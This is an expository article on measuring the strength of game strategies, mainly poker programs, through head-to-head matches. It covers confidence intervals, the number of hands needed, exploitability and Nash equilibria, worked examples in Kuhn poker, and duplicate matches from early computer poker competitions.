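# Evaluating learned game strategies by head-to-head play: winning rate, payoff variance and the number of hands needed

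## What a match between two strategies measures

In poker, Go, Stratego and Battleship, whatever one player wins the other loses. Researchers have built programs that learn to play such games, often by playing huge numbers of rounds against themselves. Training produces a strategy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. The usual way to test which of two strategies for the same game is better is a head-to-head match, in which the two programs play each other many times and the tester averages the payoffs.

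The average payoff per hand is easy to compute but can mislead. In poker, luck affects the result of a short match much more than skill does, and a small lead may be due to chance even after several hundred thousand hands. A reliable lead still applies only to the two strategies that played, and the winner may not beat a third.

### The number behind the average

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero at the end of every play. Many such games also involve chance (a shuffled deck) and hidden information (cards that only one player sees). Because of hidden information, a good strategy often has to choose moves with certain probabilities instead of following a fixed list. A poker player who bets only with strong cards reveals their strength by betting, so good players also bet with some weak cards and vary when they do it.

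A hand is one complete play of a card game, from deal to payoff. When strategy A plays in seat 1 and strategy B in seat 2, the probability of each possible course of the hand is the probability of the deal times the probabilities with which A and B choose their actions. A's expected payoff from seat 1, written v(A,B), is the sum over all possible courses of A's payoff times the probability of that course.

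The seats are rarely equal, since one player acts first or puts in a larger forced bet. A fair comparison therefore also needs the hands in which B has seat 1 and A has seat 2. A's expected payoff there is −v(B,A), because A wins what B loses. The average over both seats is

$$u(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(A,B) - v(B,A)\,]$$

and this is A's true winning rate against B, in payoff per hand. It follows at once that u(A,A) = 0. A self-play match, in which a strategy meets a copy of itself, has an answer that the tester knows beforehand, which makes it a useful check on the method.

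In a tiny game such as three-card Kuhn poker, a person can calculate u(A,B) exactly. In full-size poker the sum has far too many terms, so a match samples hands instead. Each hand is a random draw from the possible courses of play, and the average payoff over n hands is an unbiased estimate of u(A,B), meaning it is noisy but does not systematically favor either side. The match estimates only u(A,B), not how A would do against another strategy C or how much an opponent built specially to beat A could win.

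### Hold'em, and two units for measuring it

Most of the well-studied matches are in Texas hold'em, and most of those are heads-up, or played between two people or programs. Before the cards are dealt, the player in the seat called the button posts a forced bet, the small blind, and the opponent posts another, the big blind, which is usually twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards are dealt (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each step.

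A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. A player with no bet to match can also check, which costs nothing. If nobody folds, the players show their cards, and the player with the best five-card combination from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. The button acts first before the flop and last in the other three rounds. Acting last helps because the opponent has already made a choice, so the players swap seats after every hand.

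Limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack, which is the number of chips they have at the start of the hand. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) puts the heads-up limit game at 10^14 decision points and the no-limit game, as played in research competitions, at more than 10^160.

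Stakes vary from table to table, so results are given in big blinds. Computer poker researchers mostly use thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), and players mostly use big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Ten mbb/hand equals 1 bb/100. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, a benchmark for hold'em programs, note that a player who always folds loses 750 mbb/hand. This is the average of losing 1,000 in the big blind and 500 in the small blind, and it assumes that the opponent never folds first. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put the winning rate of strong professionals at around 5 bb/100, or 50 mbb/hand. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a program that played professionals, also gives 50 mbb/hand as a margin that professionals consider sizable. That margin is a twentieth of a big blind per hand, in a game where a player can win or lose 200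 big blinds in a single hand.

### Standard error and the 95% interval

Write x₁, …, xₙ for A's payoffs in n hands and x̄ for their average. The standard deviation per hand, s, is the typical distance of one payoff from the average:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The average of many hands is far less noisy than one hand. If the hands are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n payoffs has variance n·s². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The square root of that, s/√n, is the standard error, the typical error of the estimated winning rate. The averages of many independent payoffs approximately follow the normal distribution, and a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Hence the 95% confidence interval:

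$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The 95% describes how the procedure performs over repeated samples from the same population, as NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains. If a tester repeated the whole match many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain u(A,B), though any single interval either contains it or does not.

A match result can still contain a lot of noise after a million hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a self-play match of that length in heads-up no-limit hold'em, with stacks of 100 big blinds. The big blind was 2 chips, and the standard deviation was 25.962 chips, or about 13 big blinds, per hand. One copy of the strategy beat the other by 0.03871 chips per hand, or 19 mbb/hand, although the true difference is zero. The standard error is 13 mbb/hand, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to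 +45 and contains zero. But a reader who saw only the average would find a lead of nearly 2 bb/100 between two identical players, about two fifths of a strong professional's edge.

### How many hands to play

Before a match, the tester can turn the interval around and solve it for n. Suppose the aim is a 95% interval that reaches a distance d on each side of the estimate. Then 1.96·s/√n has to equal d, which gives the precision formula:

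$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

The precision formula gives enough hands to estimate the difference with known accuracy, but too few to detect a true difference of size d reliably. Suppose the tester names a winner only if the interval excludes zero, which happens when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With n from the precision formula, d equals exactly 1.96 standard errors, so the average falls below that threshold about half the time and the match misses the difference.

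To do better, d has to lie further out. A normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so an 80% chance of detection needs d to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This gives the detection formula:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

The 80% chance of detection is a convention, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes as a commonly used threshold. The textbook's examples fit the formula, with 8 samples enough to detect a mean of one standard deviation and nearly 80,000 needed for a mean of 0.01 standard deviations. Detection takes a little more than twice as many observations as the precision formula gives. In an example from *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025), with a true mean of 1.96 and a standard deviation of 10, an 80% chance of detection takes 205 observations,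 while the precision formula gives 100.

With s at 13 big blinds, as in the self-play match above, the two formulas come out as follows (rounded):

| Difference d (mbb/hand) | Same in bb/100 | Hands for an interval of ±d | Hands for an 80% chance of detecting d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 16,000 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 65,000 | 132,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 260,000 | 530,000 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1,040,000 | 2,120,000 |
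| 10 | 1 | 6,490,000 | 13,250,000 |

Halving the difference d that a match must detect quadruples the number of hands needed, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands, n. Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many hands, which is why two good programs that differ by 10 mbb/hand are so hard to rank by play alone.

Only the ratio d/s matters in either formula. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018), on experiments that compare algorithms, calls this ratio the standardized effect size, and its procedure has the experimenter start from the smallest effect worth detecting. For an edge of 50 mbb/hand in no-limit hold'em the ratio is about 0.004. Neither number comes free. The tester has to decide on d, and has to guess s from earlier matches, since s depends on both strategies and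 on the stacks. (When Burch and colleagues replaced one of the twins with a much stronger program, s barely moved, from 25.962 to 26.308 chips. A strategy that constantly bets its whole stack would move it a great deal.)

All of this assumes, among other things, that the hands are independent. Research matches therefore reset both stacks to the same size before every hand. In a tournament, chips carry over, so the result of one hand affects the next. A duplicate match deals the same cards a second time with the seats exchanged, so the two hands in a pair are not independent. The unit to count is then the pair, and n is the number of pairs.

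The strategies also have to stay fixed. A program that chooses at random between betting and checking is fixed as long as its probabilities do not change. If a human notices a weakness partway through the match and starts to attack it, the human's strategy has changed, and the average no longer estimates a single u(A,B).

Finally, the tester has to choose n in advance. Stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero makes a false result more likely, because each look at the running total is another chance for one strategy to appear better by luck. If two strategies are equal and the tester looks only once, at the end, the 95% interval wrongly excludes zero in 5% of matches. If the tester looks after each fifth of the hands and stops at the first significant result, this happens in about 14% of matches.

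### Average payoff against share of hands won

The winning rate in all these formulas is the average payoff, not the share of hands won, so a strategy can win most of its hands and still have a negative winning rate. Suppose A plays 100 hands, winning one big blind in each of 80 hands and losing five in each of the other 20. A is down 20 big blinds, a winning rate of −20 bb/100. In real poker, a strategy that bets at every pot can produce this pattern because it wins many blinds when opponents fold but loses large pots when they don't.

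The standard deviation of the payoff here is 2.4 big blinds per hand, so the standard error after 100 hands is 0.24. The 95% interval for the winning rate runs from about −0.67 to +0.27 big blinds per hand, which includes zero. The interval for the share of hands won is roughly 72% to 88%, well above one half. The tester therefore has strong evidence that A wins most of the hands but no good evidence about which strategy wins money. By the detection formula, a match would need about 1,130 hands for an 80% chance of showing that A loses money.

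Something similar seems to happen among people. Time reported that Kyle Siler, a doctoral student in sociology at Cornell University, studied 27 million hands of online six-player no-limit hold'em. He found that the more hands players won, the more money they tended to lose, because most of their wins were small and a few of their losses were very large. This correlation across players of very different skill doesn't prove that winning a hand does harm, but it is enough to rule out the share of hands won as a stand-in for profit.

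This problem does not arise in Go if every game pays +1 or −1, because winning a share p of the games then gives an average payoff of 2p − 1. The noise is also much smaller relative to the differences people care about. Between two nearly equal players, the standard deviation s is close to 1. A program that wins 55% of its games has an average payoff of 0.1, so about 780 games give an 80% chance of detecting its lead.

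### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Even if A clearly beats B in a long enough match, A may not be a good strategy in a wider sense. Game theory has definitions that help judge this.

A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, shows that against a fixed opponent, some best response always picks one definite action in each situation, without randomness. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. The value can favour one seat, but the advantage cancels when each player plays both seats equally often. A player who uses equilibrium strategies in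 both seats therefore has an expected payoff of at least zero against any opponent, but can still lose a match through bad luck.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is the amount per hand that a best response wins against the strategy, beyond the value of the game, averaged over the seats. In the notation above, it is the largest value of u(B,A) over all opponents B. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero.

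In rock-paper-scissors played for one point per round, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option with probability 1/3. No strategy beats this on average, so its exploitability is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses a point every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the exploitability of "always rock" is 1. Yet a match between the equilibrium strategy and "always rock" has an expected payoff of zero. Li and colleagues use this example to argue that a head-to-head result is a poor guide to how close a strategy is to equilibrium.

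A strategy can even beat one that is less exploitable. For example, a strategy could play rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Its best response, "always paper", wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, a gain of 0.1 points per round. The first strategy therefore has an exploitability of 0.1, but it loses to "always paper", whose exploitability is 1. Schmid points out that results can also be circular, with a first strategy beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. This happens with "always rock", "always scissors" and "always paper", so no ranking from best to worst fits their matches.

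Playing against a near-perfect opponent does not fix the problem either. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A player may take an action that is never part of equilibrium play and loses money against a perfect opponent, or may take the right actions with the wrong frequencies. An opponent who plays its equilibrium strategy profits from the first kind but not from the second. In rock-paper-scissors every mistake is of the second kind, so every strategy, however bad, ties with the equilibrium on average.

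Published exploitability figures are not always comparable, because papers define the term differently. NashConv is the sum of what each of the two players could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, divides this sum by the number of players to get exploitability, which gives 1 here, in line with the definition above. But *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls the undivided sum exploitability, so two papers can report figures for the same strategy that differ by a factor of two. The formula in *OpenHoldem* instead measures the loss against an equilibrium opponent. By that formula, "always rock" would have an exploitability of zero, which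 contradicts the paper's own example.

Exploitability is also an imperfect measure of playing strength, because it reflects only the worst case. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so they have the same exploitability, though hardly anyone would call them equally good.

Exploitability also takes a lot of computation. Finding an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree, which is quick in Kuhn poker but infeasible in heads-up no-limit hold'em. In the larger game, testers can look for an opponent that beats the strategy, for instance by training one against it. The true best response wins at least as much on average as any opponent they find, so that opponent's winning rate, measured in a match with the usual standard error, estimates a lower bound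 on exploitability.

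## Kuhn poker: a game small enough to check every number

Kuhn poker is small enough to compare a match result with the exact winning rate u(A,B), which nobody can do in full-size hold'em. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards and a single bet and found all the equilibria of the reduced game by hand.

The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The player in seat 1 checks or bets one chip. If seat 1 bets, seat 2 calls or folds. If seat 1 checks, seat 2 can check, which ends the hand, or bet one chip, and then seat 1 calls or folds. Nobody can raise. The higher card wins unless somebody folds. The winner gains two chips if a bet is called and one chip otherwise.

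There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, which makes thirty different hands. If a plan fixes an action for every card and situation, seat 1 has 27 plans and seat 2 has 64.

### The equilibria

An action is dominated if another action does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. *Mistakes in Games* (Ganzfried, 2019) lists the dominated actions in Kuhn poker: calling with the jack, folding the king, and checking the king in seat 2 after seat 1 has checked. Once both players avoid these, neither has a reason to bet the queen, because a king always calls and a jack always folds.

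The remaining choices are matters of probability. In equilibrium the players act as follows, where α can be any number from 0 to 1/3:

| Card | Seat 1 | Seat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability α, otherwise checks; folds to a bet | bets after a check with probability 1/3; folds to a bet |
| Queen | checks; calls a bet with probability α + 1/3 | checks after a check; calls a bet with probability 1/3 |
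| King | bets with probability 3α, otherwise checks; calls a bet | always bets after a check; always calls a bet |

Seat 1 therefore has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, one for each α, and seat 2 has exactly one. Seat 1 bets the king three times as often as it bluffs with the jack. Suppose seat 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. The bettor has the king three times in four, so a call loses two chips three times in four and wins two chips once in four, for an average of −1. Folding also loses exactly one chip, the ante. Seat 2 is therefore indifferent between calling and folding, which matters a great deal for testing.

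### The value of seat 1, and the hands needed to see it

The case α = 0 is the easiest to calculate, because seat 1 then checks every hand. It calls a bet with the king, calls a third of the time with the queen and folds the jack. The table shows how each deal plays out.

| Seat 1 / seat 2 | After seat 1's check | Average payoff to seat 1 | Average squared payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| J / Q | seat 2 checks and wins 1 | −1 | 1 |
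| J / K | seat 2 bets, seat 1 folds | −1 | 1 |
| Q / J | seat 2 checks 2/3 of the time (+1) or bluffs 1/3, and seat 1 then calls 1/3 (+2) or folds 2/3 (−1) | +2/3 | 4/3 |
| Q / K | seat 2 bets, seat 1 calls 1/3 (−2) or folds 2/3 (−1) | −4/3 | 2 |
| K / J | seat 2 checks 2/3 (+1) or bluffs 1/3 and gets a call (+2) | +4/3 | 2 |
| K / Q | seat 2 checks and loses 1 | +1 | 1 |

The average payoffs for the six deals add up to −1/3. Each deal has probability 1/6, so seat 1's expected payoff is −1/18, or about −0.056 chips per hand. Kuhn showed that this value is the same for every α. He found seat 1's disadvantage remarkable and attributed it to that player having to act first. But the disadvantage depends on the size of the bet, and disappears if the bet is twice the ante.

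The squared payoffs add up to 25/3, so their average is 25/18. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, 25/18 − 1/324 ≈ 1.386. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.18 chips per hand.

By the precision formula, a 95% interval of ±1/18 chip, the size of the seat disadvantage, takes about 1,720 hands. An 80% chance of detecting the disadvantage takes about 3,500 hands. An interval of ±0.01 chip takes about 53,000, even though the game has only three cards and payoffs never exceed two chips.

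The number of hands needed also depends on which equilibrium the players use. With α = 1/3, seat 1's expected payoff is still −1/18, but more bets are called, so the standard deviation rises to about 1.35 chips. An interval of ±0.01 then requires about 70,000 hands.

If two copies of a perfect player played each other and one always had seat 1, that copy would eventually show a statistically significant loss. All winning rates from here on are therefore averages over both seats.

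### Four strategies and their matches

Take four particular strategies, and let the letters stand for these from now on:

- N is the equilibrium strategy with α = 1/3. In seat 1 it always bets the king, bluffs with a third of its jacks and calls with two thirds of its queens.
- B never bets and never folds. It checks whenever it can and calls every bet.
- A bets only with the king, and folds the jack and the queen to any bet.
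- C is a best response to A. It bets every king and every jack, checks the queen, and folds the jack and the queen to a bet.

Since B never bets, A and N each win the same amount against it from either seat. A wins two chips in each of the two deals where it has the king, wins one and loses one with the queen, and loses one chip in each deal with the jack. Its total over the six deals is 2 chips, so it wins 1/3 chip per hand. N gets the same results with the king and queen, but it bluffs with a third of its jacks, and B always calls. N therefore loses an average of 4/3 chips with the jack. Its total over the six deals is 4/3 chips, so it wins only 2/9 chip per hand.

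No strategy can win more than 1/3 from B. The right play against a player who calls everything is to bet the king and never bet the jack, and A does that.

When A plays N from seat 1, A's jack loses one chip to either card. A's queen loses one chip to the king and wins 1/3 of a chip on average against the jack, because N bluffs a third of the time and A folds to the bluff. A's king wins one chip against the jack, which N folds, and 4/3 on average against the queen, which N calls with a third of the time. These six payoffs add up to −1/3, so A's expected payoff is −1/18, the equilibrium value for seat 1. With the seats exchanged, N's six payoffs also add up to −1/3, so A's expected payoff is +1/18 and its true winning rate against N, averaged over both seats, is zero.

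**C against A.** A folds everything except the king, so a bluff with the jack succeeds whenever A has the queen. In seat 1, C's jack wins one chip from the queen and loses two to the king, which is better than checking and losing one chip each time. The queen wins one and loses one, and the king wins one chip from either card. The total over the six deals is 1, or 1/6 per hand. C does better in seat 2 because A's first action shows whether it has the king. The jack still wins one chip from the queen but now loses only the ante to the king. This raises the total to 2, or 1/3 per hand. The average over the two seats is 1/4, which is A's exploitability.

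C's bluffs fail against B. C's jack loses two chips in both deals, its king wins two in both, and its queen breaks even, so C's winning rate is zero.

The table gives the winning rate of each row against each column, in chips per hand.

| | N | A | B | C | Average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | – | 0 | +2/9 | 0 | +0.074 | 0 |
| A | 0 | – | +1/3 | −1/4 | +0.028 | 1/4 |
| B | −2/9 | −1/3 | – | 0 | −0.185 | 1/3 |
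| C | 0 | +1/4 | 0 | – | +0.083 | 5/12 |

C finishes first in this tournament but is also the easiest of the four to beat. The best response to C calls its bets with the queen and, in seat 1, checks the king so that C will bluff. B does both, but it also calls with the jack, so its losses to C's kings cancel its winnings from C's bluffs. No entrant beats C, so the results don't show its weakness. C's lead also depends entirely on A's presence, since without A, C averages zero and N averages 1/9.

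### Why N cannot find A's fault

The tie between A and N follows from a short argument, which applies to any two-player zero-sum game.

N chooses its actions at random, but it could just as well make these choices before the deal and then follow one fixed plan. In seat 1 it would pick among four plans, depending on whether it bluffs with the jack and whether it calls with the queen. One of these plans is to check the jack, fold the queen to a bet and bet the king, which is what A does. N would pick this plan with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.

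Suppose N plays against itself, with one copy in each seat. The four plans in seat 1 together average −1/18, and none of them can earn more than that against the equilibrium strategy in seat 2. Each must therefore earn exactly −1/18, because a plan that earned less would pull the average below −1/18. A's plan is one of the four, so A also earns −1/18 in seat 1. The same reasoning works in seat 2, where N follows A's plan with probability 4/9, so A ties with N.

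Provost and colleagues point out that this is why an equilibrium opponent does not profit from wrong frequencies. Any strategy that uses only actions the equilibrium also uses has an expected payoff of zero against it. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) state in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that if one player in Kuhn poker plays an equilibrium strategy and neither plays a dominated one, seat 1's expected payoff is −1/18 per hand. B, however, calls with the jack and checks the king after a check, and N profits from both.

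A's fault is that it never calls with the queen. Against N this doesn't lower A's average payoff, because N's bets come from the king three times as often as from the jack, so calling would average −1, the same as folding. The fault lowers A's payoff only against an opponent that bluffs more often than N, such as C.

So the choice of opponent determines what a match can show about A:

| Opponent | A's true winning rate | What a long match shows |
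|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | a tie, after any number of hands |
| B | +1/3 | A beats B by more than N does |
| C | −1/4 | A loses; about 150 hands give an 80% chance of detecting it |

A tester could also try to separate A from N by their scores against B. The two scores come from separate matches, so their variances add: 1.89 for A's payoff per hand and 2.28 for N's. The difference to detect is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9. The number of hands in each match is then

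$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(1.89 + 2.28)}{(1/9)^2} \approx 2{,}650$$

for an 80% chance of detection. After all that play the tester would most likely conclude, correctly, that A earns more from B. A tester who took this as a ranking of general strength would put the strategy with exploitability 1/4 above the one with exploitability 0.

### Larger decks and a published tournament

Ganzfried's results suggest that an equilibrium opponent gains from more kinds of errors in larger games than in three-card Kuhn poker, though far from all of them. He defines a mistake as a strategy or action that no equilibrium uses. In Kuhn poker with a deck of 100 cards, each player has 400 actions. Only two of seat 1's actions and three of seat 2's are dominated, but 93 for each player, nearly a quarter, are mistakes. The rest all appear in some equilibrium. Since a blend of equilibrium strategies is itself an equilibrium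 strategy, the argument above implies that a player who avoids the mistakes ties with every equilibrium opponent, however often it plays each of the remaining actions.

A tournament in ordinary Kuhn poker shows how this affects a ranking. In *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Gibson (2013) calculated the exact winning rates between six strategies. One chose its actions uniformly at random. ND never called with the jack or folded the king, but otherwise played at random. NID did the same, except that it also never bet the queen. The other three were equilibrium strategies that bet the king in seat 1 with probability 3α, set to 0, 0.5 and 1.

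NID tied with all three equilibrium strategies. It won 187 thousandths of a chip per hand from the random player, more than any of them did, but two of them won more than its 31 thousandths from ND. Over all opponents it averaged 43 thousandths, compared with 33, 34 and 36 for the equilibrium strategies. Yet NID's exploitability works out at 1/12 chip, or 83 thousandths. When Gibson repeatedly eliminated the lowest scorer and recalculated the averages, NID and the equilibrium strategies shared first place. Ganzfried's later account of a tournament with the same six types of player puts the equilibrium strategies ahead of NID, but Gibson's table doesn't support that for total winnings.

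The equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable either. Against the random player they won 111, 138 and 166 thousandths, in order of how often they bet the king. Against ND the order reversed, with 55, 34 and 13. All three have exploitability zero and tie with one another, so neither a match between them nor a best response can distinguish them. Playing them against a weak opponent can, but which strategy wins the most depends on the opponent.

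### Finding the best response by playing

In these examples the tester knows A's strategy and can calculate C, but usually the opponent's strategy is unknown. Hoehn and colleagues studied how quickly a player in seat 1 of Kuhn poker could learn to exploit an unknown, fixed strategy in seat 2. Once dominated actions are removed, the learner has only two probabilities to estimate: how often the opponent bluffs with the jack and how often it calls with the queen. The possible pairs of values form a square made up of six regions, each with a single fixed plan that is the best response throughout the region.

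Even so, estimating the two probabilities took about 200 hands to approach the maximum winning rate against one typical opponent, and several hundred against most of the others. A second method, which used the payoffs to learn which of several ready-made plans worked best, had still not reached that level after 900 hands. For matches of 50 to 400 hands, exploring for about 50 hands and then switching to the best guess was a good compromise.

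The researchers also had the learner explore with different equilibrium strategies, which are safe while it knows nothing. It usually learned faster with those that bet the king in seat 1 more than 70% of the time. In Kuhn's family of equilibrium strategies, a seat 1 player who bets the king more often also bluffs more often with the jack, and so sees more of the opponent's responses to bets.

### Measuring both safety and exploitation in 2026

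This question now matters in practice because some programs adapt to their opponents. In 2026, two groups reported results against an equilibrium player separately from results against weak players. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program that reads the previous hands of a session before it acts. They tested it in Kuhn poker against seven fixed weak strategies from its training and seven new ones, and calculated exactly how much an equilibrium strategy and a best response would win from each.

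One of their seven training opponents, which they call the nit, plays exactly like A. The equilibrium strategy wins 0.0000 from it and a best response wins 0.250, in line with the figures above. Another opponent, with nearly the opposite style, bets every jack and calls every bet with the queen. The equilibrium and a best response win the same amounts from it as from the nit. Against an opponent that never bets and folds to every bet, a best response bets every hand and wins a full chip each time, while the equilibrium wins 0.144.

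(That last figure depends on α. Murgoci and colleagues state that they use α = 1/3, but with that value the equilibrium would win 2/9, or 0.222. Their table matches α = 0.1.)

Against the seven training opponents, their program won about 0.38 chips per hand, close to the 0.41 that best responses would average. The equilibrium strategy averages 0.079. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the program, its winnings fell to 0.09, so nearly all of its gain over equilibrium came from adapting. Against the new opponents, its winnings stayed around 0.10 chips per hand over the course of training but rose steadily as a share of the best response's winnings. An average in chips gives most weight to the opponents with the most to lose, so progress against the harder ones barely changes it. The share is unreliable against opponents near equilibrium, where the maximum winnings are almost zero,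 so the researchers left out one opponent whose best response wins only 0.001.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) used Leduc poker in *StratFormer*. This somewhat larger game has two jacks, two queens, two kings and a second betting round after one public card. They built twelve opponents from an equilibrium strategy by shifting its probabilities only in situations where it already mixed between actions. The opponents had flaws such as calling, folding or raising too much, and their exploitabilities ranged from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand.

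By the argument above, an equilibrium player should tie with all twelve. In matches of 9,000 hands, its winning rates against them ranged from −0.047 to +0.041 big blinds per hand and averaged very close to zero. It scored −0.037 against a copy of itself, which gives an idea of the noise. The results of these matches therefore did not distinguish an opponent that loses 1.26 big blinds per hand to a best response from a perfect player.

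Caen and colleagues' adaptive program won 0.839 from that opponent. To reduce the effect of luck, they tested the program and the equilibrium strategy on the same deals and reported the difference in winnings, which averaged +0.106 big blinds per hand over the twelve opponents. Against the equilibrium player, the program did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium strategy, so adapting may have reduced its winnings, but they gave no interval for this figure.

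Caen and colleagues gave 95% intervals for the twelve differences, calculated from the averages of three separate runs with the usual multiplier of 1.96. Because three values give only a rough idea of the spread, the correct multiplier is 4.3, from Student's t distribution, and the intervals are less than half as wide as they should be. After the correction, five of the program's gains remain clear, including the largest. One loss also remains clear, against an opponent that calls slightly too often, where the program earned 0.171 big blinds per hand less than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much, the same error that costs C its winnings against B.

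## The first computer poker competitions: the same cards from both seats

Researchers have to rely on matches to evaluate programs for full-size hold'em. The University of Alberta hosted the first annual competition for hold'em programs in 2006, at the conference of the AAAI, an association of artificial intelligence researchers. The organisers needed a way to limit the effect of luck and a rule for turning pairwise results into a ranking.

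### Five programs and 312,000 hands

Littman and Zinkevich, in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, describe two tournaments of heads-up limit hold'em, each with four programs that all played one another. In the bankroll tournament, each pair played 40,000 hands, and the program with the highest total winnings came first. In the series tournament, each pair played 12,000 hands, and the ranking depended on how many opponents a program beat.

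Kan (2007), a member of the Alberta research group, which also competed, describes the entrants in *Postgame Analysis of Poker Decisions*. The group's program, Hyperborean, switched between two approximate equilibrium strategies depending on which was doing better. Teppo Salonen's BluffBot used only one. GS2, from Carnegie Mellon University, worked out its play for the last two betting rounds during the hand, and was too slow for the bankroll tournament, which allowed seven seconds per hand. Monash BPP, from Monash University in Australia, revised its beliefs after every hand. Teddy, by Morten Lynge of Denmark, raised almost all the time.

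The researchers reported winnings in small bets, the size of a bet in the first two rounds. In limit hold'em a small bet equals the big blind, so 0.05 small bets per hand is 50 mbb/hand. The bankroll tournament ended as follows, in mbb/hand with standard errors:

| | Hyperborean | BluffBot | Monash BPP | Teddy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | – | +51 ± 17 | +723 ± 16 | +407 ± 25 | +393 |
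| BluffBot | −51 ± 17 | – | +527 ± 20 | −190 ± 29 | +95 |
| Monash BPP | −723 ± 16 | −527 ± 20 | – | +1,168 ± 43 | −27 |
| Teddy | −407 ± 25 | +190 ± 29 | −1,168 ± 43 | – | −462 |

Below Hyperborean, the results go in a circle. BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy and Teddy beat BluffBot, each by more than six standard errors, so more hands would not have produced a consistent order.

### Dealing the cards twice

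The competition used duplicate matches, which go like this:

1. The organisers generate the cards for a series of deals (1,000 in 2006).
2. Programs A and B play the series, changing seats after every hand as usual.
3. The organisers restart both programs to clear their memories. Otherwise a program could remember the opponent's cards.
4. A and B play the same deals again. Each now has the seat and the private cards that the other had before, and the public cards stay the same.
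5. The organisers add A's payoffs from the two halves.

Let X be A's payoff when it first plays a deal, and Y its payoff in the replay. Suppose that both have standard deviation s, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if a good result in one half tends to go with a bad result in the other. The variance of the pair's average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{X+Y}{2}\right)=\frac{s^2+s^2+2\rho s^2}{4}=\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

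For two hands with unrelated cards, ρ is zero and the variance is s²/2. A duplicate match therefore needs 1 + ρ times as many hands as an ordinary match for the same precision, so it helps only if ρ is negative. In poker ρ is normally negative, because A holds the stronger cards in one half and the weaker cards in the other.

Duplicate play would cancel all the luck between two very simple players that Billings and Kan matched in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*. One always raises and the other always calls. Neither ever folds, so each puts seven small bets into every pot, and the true winning rate is zero. Yet one of them finished an ordinary match of 100,000 hands 26 mbb/hand ahead, and the lead in a second match was 30 mbb/hand. In a duplicate match, the caller would win seven small bets with one set of cards and lose seven with the other, so every pair of hands would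 add up to zero.

Real programs do not play that predictably, so they gain less. Billings and Kan measured the gain for PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, two approximate equilibrium programs from Alberta, over 400,000 deals played from both sides. The standard deviation was 4.75 small bets for a single hand and 1.643 for the average of a pair. Solving the formula for ρ gives −0.76. Billings and Kan report an 8.36-fold reduction in variance, but they compare a pair with a single hand. A pair takes two hands to play, so the number of hands needed falls by a factor of about 4.2.

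The table below extends the calculation to other matches. All but the first two rows use an assumed standard deviation of 5 small bets per hand, which Kan calls reasonable for this game.

| Match | Standard deviation of a pair's average (small bets) | Implied ρ | Hands needed, relative to an ordinary match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call / always raise | 0 | −1 | – |
| PsOpti4 / PsOpti6 | 1.64 | −0.76 | 24% |
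| Hyperborean 2011 / Cepheus | 1.22 | −0.88 | 12% |
| Hyperborean / BluffBot, 2006 | 2.45 | −0.52 | 48% |
| Hyperborean / GS2, 2006 | 2.96 | −0.30 | 70% |

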